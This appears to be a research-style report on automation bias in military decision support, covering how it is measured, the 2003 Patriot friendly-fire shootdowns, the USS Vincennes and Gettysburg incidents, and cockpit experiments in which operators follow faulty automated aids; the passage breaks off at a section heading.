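# Automation Bias in Military Human-Machine Teams: Testing Whether Operators Detect and Report AI Errors

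## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert, when other available evidence shows that the machine is wrong. Psychologists first studied it in aviation and later in medicine. It now concerns armed forces too, because their personnel increasingly use software to help identify what they see and decide how to respond. Suppose a targeting display labels a vehicle hostile, while a live camera feed on a second screen in the operator's view shows people loading furniture onto it. The operator has time to check the feed and the authority to reject the label. If the operator accepts the label anyway, and the vehicle belongs to a family leaving town, that is probably automation bias.

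The software behind the display is a decision-support system, which analyses data and gives a person a recommendation, a classification or ranked options, but leaves the decision to them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists military tasks that these systems can now assist with, including telling friendly forces from hostile ones, generating courses of action, routing units, allocating supplies and deciding which casualties to treat first. Most of the systems are still in development, but some are in the field. Ukrainian forces use Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to pool battlefield sensor data and draw recommendations from it, and US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System to speed up targeting in the war against Iran.

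Accepting the false label is a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert. For example, the camera feed shows a missile launcher under a tarpaulin, but the display doesn't flag it and the operator does nothing. In a definition of automation bias that covers both errors, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues said that people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Researchers still quote this definition, for instance in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring.

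Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. If the system makes no errors during a shift, an operator's complacency will not show in the results. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Some later reviewers use the two terms interchangeably. Testers do better to distinguish them, because measuring how often operators check the system requires different recordings from measuring what they finally decide.

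The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give better results. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. A test that rewarded operators simply for disagreeing with the machine would have given that crew a high score.

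Trust is distinct from automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, adopt a standard definition of trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an automated agent will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. Reliance is what the person does with the agent's output. An operator may distrust a system but follow it because there is no time for anything else, or trust it and still check every label. Trust calibration is the match between how far an operator trusts a system and how reliable it is in the situation at hand. A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires a record of the operator's decisions.

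### When following a wrong machine is reasonable

Suppose the system and the operator each label cases as hostile or not hostile. The system is right 95% of the time, the operator working alone is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases they will disagree about 23 times, with the system right in 19 of those cases and the operator in 4. An operator who always defers to the system will make 5 errors in 100 cases, and one who never defers will make 20. Deferring is the better policy, so the 5 errors that result from it are not evidence of bias.

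Whether reversing a label improves accuracy depends on how reliable the contrary evidence is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the camera feed contradicts 45 of them (90%) and 19 of the 950 right ones (2%). A label that the feed contradicts is then wrong about 70% of the time (45 of 64), and an operator who reverses every such label is right 97.6% of the time, compared with 95% for one who always follows the machine. If the feed instead contradicts 20% of the right labels, a contradicted label is wrong only 19% of the time, and following the machine gives more right answers than reversing it.

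The best decision may depend on how much harm each kind of error does, not only on how often the operator is right. If striking the wrong vehicle is more than about four times as bad as letting a hostile one go, the operator should hold fire even when the chance that the vehicle isn't hostile is only 19%. The time needed to check also matters. Ten seconds spent on a second screen does little harm when the vehicle is parked, but may be too long when a missile is inbound.

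The usual definition of appropriate reliance ignores all this. It asks people to accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which nobody can know at the moment of decision. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that it also produces contradictions. When a human-AI team does worse than the AI alone, the people in it seem to rely on the AI too little; yet several experiments trace most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice. Their own definition looks only at cases where person and machine start out with different answers, because agreement reveals nothing about whom the person followed:

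γ = Pr[final decision = machine's answer | machine's answer ≠ person's own answer]

The framework then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and picks the answer with the better expected payoff. The person's shortfall has two parts. Reliance loss comes from deferring too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from deferring in the wrong cases. Discrimination loss can be large even when the overall amount of deference is right. For example, suppose an operator reverses 64 labels in every 1,000, exactly as many as the good camera feed would justify, but chooses them at random. The operator would then be correct about 89% of the time, well below the machine alone. The method's practical drawback is that the operator must commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, whereas in the targeting example the label is already on the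 screen.

A test of automation bias needs both a case with a known right answer and evidence that the operator could have used in the time available. Testers usually know the right answer because they have planted an error, meaning they deliberately inserted a wrong output. Incidents outside the laboratory seldom meet both conditions as clearly, but some come close. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the UK Post Office relied on faulty accounting software and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted. Its managers had substantial evidence against the software, and they could keep believing its output only by believing that the people who ran their branches were committing mass theft.

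A test also needs a comparison with unaided people, since they make mistakes too. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, pooled four healthcare experiments in which some participants saw wrong computer advice and others worked on the same cases without it. Participants who saw the advice made errors in 231 of 427 decisions (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) in the control group. The advice raised the risk of error by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%), a much smaller effect than the 54% error rate alone suggests. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 students work with correct support, with incorrect support and with none, so that both omission and commission errors could be compared with an unaided baseline.

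Goddard prefers a stricter count of "negative consultations", in which a person has the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches to a wrong answer. In four studies of text-based medical aids, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. Researchers still measure the bias this way, for example in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer advice in pathology. The count leaves out people who would have reached the right answer alone but never formed their own view because the advice came first, so it probably understates the problem on displays that show the label first.

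### From looking to reporting

An operator has several chances to stop a wrong label. The operator first has to look at the contrary evidence, which testers can check with eye-tracking or a log of the windows the operator opened. But an operator who has already accepted the label can look at the camera feed and not notice that the vehicle doesn't match it. Testers therefore also have to find out whether the operator recognised a conflict, by asking during a pause in the exercise or by having the operator think aloud. Both methods risk prompting the suspicion they are meant to measure.

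The operator must then decide whether to accept the system's output. An operator may see the furniture, notice that it fits badly with "hostile", and still conclude that the system has information the camera does not show. If the operator does change the decision, someone must still act on it. An override is an action that stops, reverses or replaces what the machine proposes or is doing. Overrides matter most under supervisory control, where the machine runs the process and a person only monitors and intervenes, because a change of mind has no effect there until someone acts on it. The operator may not know which control to use, or may need a superior's permission and not get it in time.

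The last step is reporting the error. An operator who rejects the label saves one vehicle, but if nobody tells the people who maintain the system, the next operator faces the same fault, perhaps on a night when the camera is down. The reporting rate is the share of detected errors that operators pass on to someone who can correct the system.

In a hypothetical test with 20 planted errors, an operator looks at the contrary evidence in 16 cases, recognises the conflict in 12, changes the decision in 10, overrides the system in 9 and reports 3. A tester who records only the final action learns that 11 errors got through. Recording every step also reveals that in four of those 11 cases the operator never looked at the contrary evidence, which a better screen layout might fix, and that in one the operator changed the decision but did not carry it out, which suggests a problem with controls or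 authority. It also shows that the operator reported 3 of the 12 conflicts they recognised.

### Counting the outcomes

The decision itself has four possible outcomes. The table shows them with invented results for two operators, who each judge 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong. Silence counts as an output here because "no alert" is advice that nothing is there. Accepting that advice when it is wrong is an omission error.

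| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (80) | Sound reliance: A 72, B 48 | Needless objection (false alarm): A 8, B 32 |
| Advice is wrong (20) | Commission or omission error (miss): A 8, B 3 | Error caught (hit): A 12, B 17 |

Agreement rates do not separate these cells. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) examined more than 15,000 decisions by 330 medical practitioners. They found that people and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely between settings. Operator A agrees with the machine in 80 cases out of 100 and operator B in 51, but a commander cannot tell from these figures which of them to put on watch.

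Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, gives a better answer. It treats each wrong output as a signal and asks how well the operator picks signals out from the rest. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the operator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the operator flags. Two measures follow:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

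c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the operator tells wrong outputs from right ones, and is 0 when the operator cannot tell them apart. The response criterion, c, measures the operator's general readiness to object. It is negative for an operator who objects freely and positive for one who wants strong grounds first.

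Operator A flags 12 of the 20 wrong outputs (60%) and 8 of the 80 correct ones (10%). That gives d′ = 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53, and a c of about 0.51. Operator B flags 17 of the wrong outputs (85%) and 32 of the correct ones (40%), for a d′ of about 1.29 and a c of about −0.39. B catches more errors but is worse at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. If A flagged outputs more readily and caught 17 errors, the model predicts that A would also flag about 25 correct outputs, compared with B's 32.

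Operator B lets through five fewer errors than the other operator but raises 24 more needless objections. At their current performance, B is therefore the better choice only if a missed error does more than about five times the harm of a needless objection. That is easy to believe when the error would lead to a strike on a wrongly identified vehicle. It is less clear for a system that must stop incoming missiles, because a needless objection there can also lead to deaths.

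Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, show why the distinction matters in practice with the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because they become less ready to object, so remedies meant to sharpen their perception would fail. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same reasoning to people who supervise AI. An operator with a low d′ may need better evidence or more time with it, while one with a high c may see the errors well enough but need a reason, or permission, to speak up.

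Recommendations can shift the criterion without visibly changing performance. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, with simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions of the task, but c was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation than with no AI, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who could explore the evidence but received no recommendation had a c close to that of the unaided group. A hit meant finding a theme, not catching an AI error, so the result shows that people accepted weaker evidence for "yes" but does not directly show that they became less ready to challenge the AI.

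The two measures have limits that matter for small military samples. The model assumes that the evidence varies equally for right and wrong outputs. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that testing this assumption requires graded answers, such as "almost certainly wrong" or "possibly wrong", rather than plain yes-or-no ones. If an operator flags every planted error or none, z becomes infinite, so analysts commonly add half a case to each of the four cells. With only 20 planted errors, each d′ in the example has a standard error of roughly 0.35, so the gap between A and B could easily be chance. Confirming a difference of that size would take something like 1,600 outputs per operator. Planting errors more densely saves time but distorts the results, because operators who see one wrong output in every five will probably grow more suspicious than they would with a system that fails once in a thousand.

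### How common the bias is

Goddard's review began with 13,821 papers and kept 74 studies. It found automation bias across research fields and in most forms of decision support, though a few studies did not find it even under conditions likely to produce it. Most studies also found that people did better with the aid than without it. In one, clinicians' correct answers rose from 29% to 50% after they used the system, although they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases. Because decision aids usually improve overall performance, the errors from automation bias are easy to overlook.

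Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic about remedies. They found the bias in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Goddard's evidence is slightly more encouraging. One study found that training helped, particularly against commission errors, and two found that people watched more carefully when they had to answer for their decisions. A later experiment supports both reviews on expertise. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. On wrong suggestions, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82%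 to 46%. Experience reduced the effect considerably but did not come close to removing it. These effects are among the largest in the literature, but the experiment deliberately built trust in the system and then made it fail far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with current AI tools and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. People corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. The effect of effort is partly rational, since checking is less worthwhile when it takes more work, but the effect of attitude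 is harder to justify. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and found that explanations attached to AI advice often fail to reduce the bias and can even strengthen misplaced trust. They see more promise in having people verify the output themselves.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from civilians. Only three of the 74 studies Goddard reviewed were military, and in 2026 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin still described behavioural research on automation bias in military settings as limited.

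## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Much of the military evidence comes from accidents. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews operating Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Each time, Patriot had reported an incoming missile that did not exist.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how crews control the system. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years. Patriot's radar detects an object and its software classifies it. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can still abort the missile in flight in either mode. The modes therefore differ in what happens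 when an operator freezes, a difference that laboratory experiments on consent and veto isolate more cleanly.

Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and misidentification is much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army changed that guidance with the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step of an engagement. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds then persuaded the Army to rely on automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues note that it was the default in official guidance by 2002.

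### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. They received no answer and fired, which the rules of engagement allowed as self-defence.

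The crew had little evidence against the label. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could have queried the aircraft in an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. The British board of inquiry judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a complete power failure would presumably have prevented that reply too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought a fuller picture would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

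The other clue was the flight path. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado fitted it. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The crew might have been able to radio a neighbouring battery in a minute, but almost certainly not in ten seconds.

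According to the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves, so they could have saved the Tornado by withholding the launch. Kahn and colleagues also report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed a wrong classification. Hawley gives more weight to automatic mode, in which the crew would have had to intervene to stop the engagement. In either mode, the Tornado shootdown is a weak example of automation bias, because the silent transponder supported the machine's classification and most of the contrary evidence never reached the van.

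### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. They ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. Patriot could still track and classify targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying over central Iraq, returning to their carrier. According to the official summary described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the command centre, which also designated the track a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, detected what seemed to be the same missile and concluded that it was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident".

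That confidence may have had little basis. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, cites an analysis suggesting that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could generate false ballistic-missile tracks. Hawley also attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. If the radars interfered with each other, the two batteries' detections were not independent, and their agreement should have added little confidence.

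The tactical director at battalion headquarters then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order worked as an order to fire, and the first available launcher engaged the track. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

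The Washington Post reported instead that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If that is right, people accepted a false track and decided to act on it, which looks like a commission error. In Hawley's account, the director had accepted the track but had not yet decided to fire, and the fatal mistake was about what the controls would do. Teaching operators to doubt classifications might prevent the error the Post describes, but preventing the one Hawley describes would also require a display that made the firing mode hard to forget.

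The evidence that could have stopped the engagement is less clear than for the Tornado. A ballistic missile flies much faster than an F/A-18, but the official summary did not explain how operators confused the two. An Army board of inquiry concluded that there was enough evidence after the launch to end the engagement, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias and doubted that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18. US Central Command, which ran the war, later said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Neither account gives the exact time available, though the reports came seconds apart. Any of three controls would have prevented the shootdown: leaving the launchers on standby, switching the batteries to semi-automatic mode before readying them, or aborting the missile in flight.

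### Two errors in eleven engagements

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, by including one in which an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him. The battery didn't fire, so that incident counts as friendly fire but not as a wrong launch.

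Eleven engagements are too few to establish a rate. A 95% confidence interval around 2 in 11 runs from about 2% to 52%, and it assumes that the engagements were independent and took place under the same conditions. The conditions were not the same, because commanders changed the procedure after the first shootdown.

The rate also depends heavily on how many real missiles Iraq fired. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the nine missile engagements with about 41,000 coalition sorties. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. Mistaking friendly aircraft for missiles that rarely would still produce two false missiles for every nine real ones, because there were so few real ones. With 90 real missiles and the same two mistakes, the error rate would have been about 2%.

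These figures also cannot show how well the crews judged the software. They omit any false classifications that crews noticed and rejected, so they cannot be used to calculate a hit rate or a d′. They also lack a comparison group of unaided crews. The shootdowns show that trained crews could miss a wrong classification and kill someone as a result, but not what proportion of wrong classifications crews missed.

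### Trust as doctrine

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

They concluded that the Army had taught crews to trust Patriot. Its air defence culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The British board described the training in nearly the same terms. This makes it one of the better-supported parts of the diagnosis, although the British and American investigators shared information. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews did not learn this from their training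 or operating procedures, so they had no particular reason to doubt what they saw.

Training also consisted largely of rote drills, and a crew could qualify by following procedures correctly without ever questioning a classification. Hawley adds that automatic mode offered few "decision leverage points", where operators could influence the engagement logic while it ran. Operators who had doubts could do little short of stopping the engagement.

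Inexperience made this worse. After 1991 the Army shortened training and staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers. It often put newcomers in key posts in the control van and at battalion headquarters, and routine reassignments moved people out of those posts before they became proficient. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. Researchers have since studied this kind of skill loss in pilots and doctors.

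Hawley's best-known conclusion from this is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". To know when to stop a launch, an operator needs an independent picture of the airspace and some knowledge of how the software fails. An operator with neither can only approve what the software proposes or object at random. In signal detection terms, such an operator has a d′ near zero, so making them readier to object would let through real missiles as well as friendly aircraft.

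*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines "positive human control" as the operator consciously working out whether to shoot, rather than merely going along with a recommendation. It also describes a "Catch-22" in which designers automate a task because they think the machine will do it better than a person, then expect a person to notice when the machine is wrong.

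If the Catch-22 is as serious as they say, better training may not solve it. Hawley recommends longer and harder training, but he also writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this kind of supervision, and that it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The evidence does not show how much training would help, because his team studied the accidents afterwards and did not compare well-trained crews with poorly trained ones. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. Having formed his theory before the shootdowns counts in its favour, but it also means he was hardly a neutral investigator.

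### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, responded immediately by withdrawing their authority to fire, even in self-defence, and requiring its own approval for every shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to engage.

The Army's later changes were more measured. It accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong, added oversight to engagement decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. Instructors now teach crews to query the system to confirm or disconfirm a classification, which should get more operators to look for contrary evidence. But as of 2017 the Army had not made training much longer, and crew members still changed jobs too soon.

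In 2006, the Army tested PDB-6, a software update developed partly to correct the problems of 2003. It also tried out a larger command team, since it had come to doubt that two people in a van could manage engagements alone. Hawley reports that friendly shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. However, the test unit had completed its training events without reaching its performance goals, so it is unclear how much of the problem lay in the software and how much in the crews. Army evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the existing training standard prepared them for. The request to release the software mostly left these problems out. Observers had noticed and reported the errors, but their findings had little effect on the people deciding whether to field the system.

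In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not go as planned and crews met situations they had not trained for. He gives no counts, so we cannot tell whether the incidents had become rarer. His observation suggests that crews tested on familiar scenarios may learn to recognise the scenarios instead of learning to check the system. The Defense Science Board recommended training with "unbriefed surprises" for a similar reason.

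### Software, identification and procurement

The official inquiries identified a wider range of causes. The British board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, only one of which was firing doctrine and crew training. The others included the broad definition of an anti-radiation missile, the rules of engagement, the failed transponder and the planning of air routes. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the crew.

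The Defense Science Board also began with identification. It said that the encrypted IFF system had "performed very poorly", that training exercises had already revealed the problem, and that it could not understand why nobody had fixed it. It then criticised air defence systems for sharing so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". After that, it turned to Patriot's largely automatic operation and operators' training to trust it, which it thought suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

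Ding considers an earlier cause, the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" process, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its users try it out near the end, when major changes are too expensive. He points out that testers had found that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the developers had not corrected the fault and the Army had not included it in operator training. A similar failure occurred in 1991, when a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran left a Patriot battery unable to intercept a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew of the error and had written a patch, but did not treat it as urgent because they assumed that crews would restart the computer more often.

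Hawley and Ding agree about much of this. Ding relies on Hawley's work, and Hawley traces the operators' failings to decisions that designers and commanders made years earlier. They differ over how much a better crew could have achieved. Ding thinks it unlikely that even experienced operators could have reduced the risk substantially, because they had so little time and information. The Tornado shootdown only partly supports him. By the British account, a crew less committed to firing early might have waited long enough for the software to correct itself. But waiting is dangerous when the missile is real, and a narrower definition of an anti-radiation missile might have prevented the false label regardless of the crew's skill. Ding's wider theory is harder to assess, because the three American accidents and one success he examines cannot show how often the same way of buying software produces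 systems that work safely.

### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends warships against aircraft and missiles, offers almost the same choices as Patriot. It can leave identification to the crew, identify tracks automatically, recommend targets or fire without further approval. Kahn and colleagues argue that the systems differ mainly in how the two services use them. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to seek other information. But it also required them to assume a contact was hostile if time was short and no correct reply came, so a crew following that rule might well have fired on the Tornado too.

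Kahn and colleagues use the USS Vincennes as an example of the opposite failure, in which the crew overruled a correct civilian identification by Aegis. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988 when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues add that Aegis showed the plane climbing, while the crew reported it descending.

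The Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports part of this. The investigation found that the airliner was climbing and had stayed within its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Ding also reports that the investigation found Aegis had supplied accurate data, including the plane's altitude. The crew's report of a descent was therefore wrong, and the ship had information that could have corrected it.

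The claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian is more doubtful. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says that the ship received both a civilian transponder signal from the airliner and a military one, most likely from an F-14 fighter on the ground at the airliner's departure airport. An operator wrongly linked the military signal to the airliner. The officer in charge of air defence accepted the link because Iranian military aircraft were known to transmit both kinds. So the crew had to reconcile conflicting signals rather than overrule a clear civilian identification.

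The display also made altitude easy to misread. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive readings during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on the system in the 1970s, told Ding that he had argued for a rate-of-change indicator. His managers had some reasonable objections, including limited screen space and the risk of overloading operators with information.

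Alternatively, the crew may have received correct information about the wrong aircraft. In a reconstruction that Ding discusses, Aegis changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and then assigned 4474 to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about 4474 would have learned that it was descending, which was true of the Navy plane. Ding also mentions a simpler explanation, that someone mistook the decreasing distance to the airliner for its altitude.

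The crew had little time to sort this out. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* describes a period of 3 minutes and 45 seconds after the airliner took off, during which one team in the command centre was also fighting the gunboats. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that after the investigation the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and test Aegis operators psychologically. The Vincennes is poor evidence of algorithm aversion because it is not clear that the crew knowingly rejected the accurate data they failed to use, and one of their mistakes was to trust a military signal that came from another aircraft.

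The Navy's emphasis on human judgement did not prevent a more recent accident involving the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) describes how the ship destroyed one American jet over the Red Sea in December 2024 and narrowly missed another. The ship had misidentified a friendly aircraft as an anti-ship missile. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but investigators found that the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

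## Cockpit experiments with contradictory instruments

Accident investigators can rarely establish exactly what a crew saw, or what the same crew would have done without the machine. In the 1990s a group of psychologists working with NASA found a way to control both. They gave people a simulated cockpit with an automated aid that was usually right. On a few occasions, chosen in advance, the aid either gave a wrong instruction, which tested for commission errors, or gave no prompt when something needed doing, which tested for omission errors. Each time, the ordinary instruments on the same screen showed the correct information. Many later tests of automation bias are variations on this design.

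### Students with a fallible aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known version of this experiment in 1999. Aviation Today (2000) called it the first study to directly compare cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or one of four gauges entered a red zone, and a different button if three gauges did so at once. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student looking elsewhere could miss the event.

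Half the students had an Automated Monitoring Aid, which announced events in one corner of the screen and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The other students flew without an aid.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the aid caused omission errors. It gives only a rate for commission errors, because the students without the aid received no wrong instructions and so can't serve as a comparison.

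Students still performed better overall with the aid. On the 88 events where it worked properly, aided students responded correctly to 83 and unaided students to 72. Over all 100 events, the scores were 88.7 and 83.7. This overall gap probably understates the benefit, because the totals add up only if the unaided students received full marks for the six events on which they could not make a commission error.

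The aided students' tracking did not differ significantly from the other group's, though it should have been better if they were saving their attention for the joystick. They also found the task just as difficult and reported just as much effort. They underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. A questionnaire about trust would have suggested that they were too wary of the aid, but their decisions on the planted errors showed that they were not wary enough. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges tended to make more errors of both kinds.

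### Professional pilots and a false engine fire

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported tests on professional pilots rather than undergraduates earning course credit, who might have been careless. The pilots flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens display most of the flight information. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. During the flight, the crew-alerting display showed a false fire warning.

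Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. By their own later judgement, the shutdown was the wrong choice, though one could defend it as a precaution because hesitating over a real fire may be worse than losing an engine.

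The result would be stronger with a comparison group that never saw the false message. Aviation Today mentions a separate study with something closer to such a group. In that study, 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists. If the shutdown was a mistake there too, a quarter of pilots made it without the automatic equipment.

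Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A pilot who had shut down a healthy engine might sincerely recall other signs of a fire. Accident investigators who interview the crew may therefore hear that the instruments agreed with the machine when they contradicted it. Tests that ask operators afterwards what they noticed have the same weakness, so testers need a separate record of what the screens displayed.

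### Not looking, and looking without acting on it

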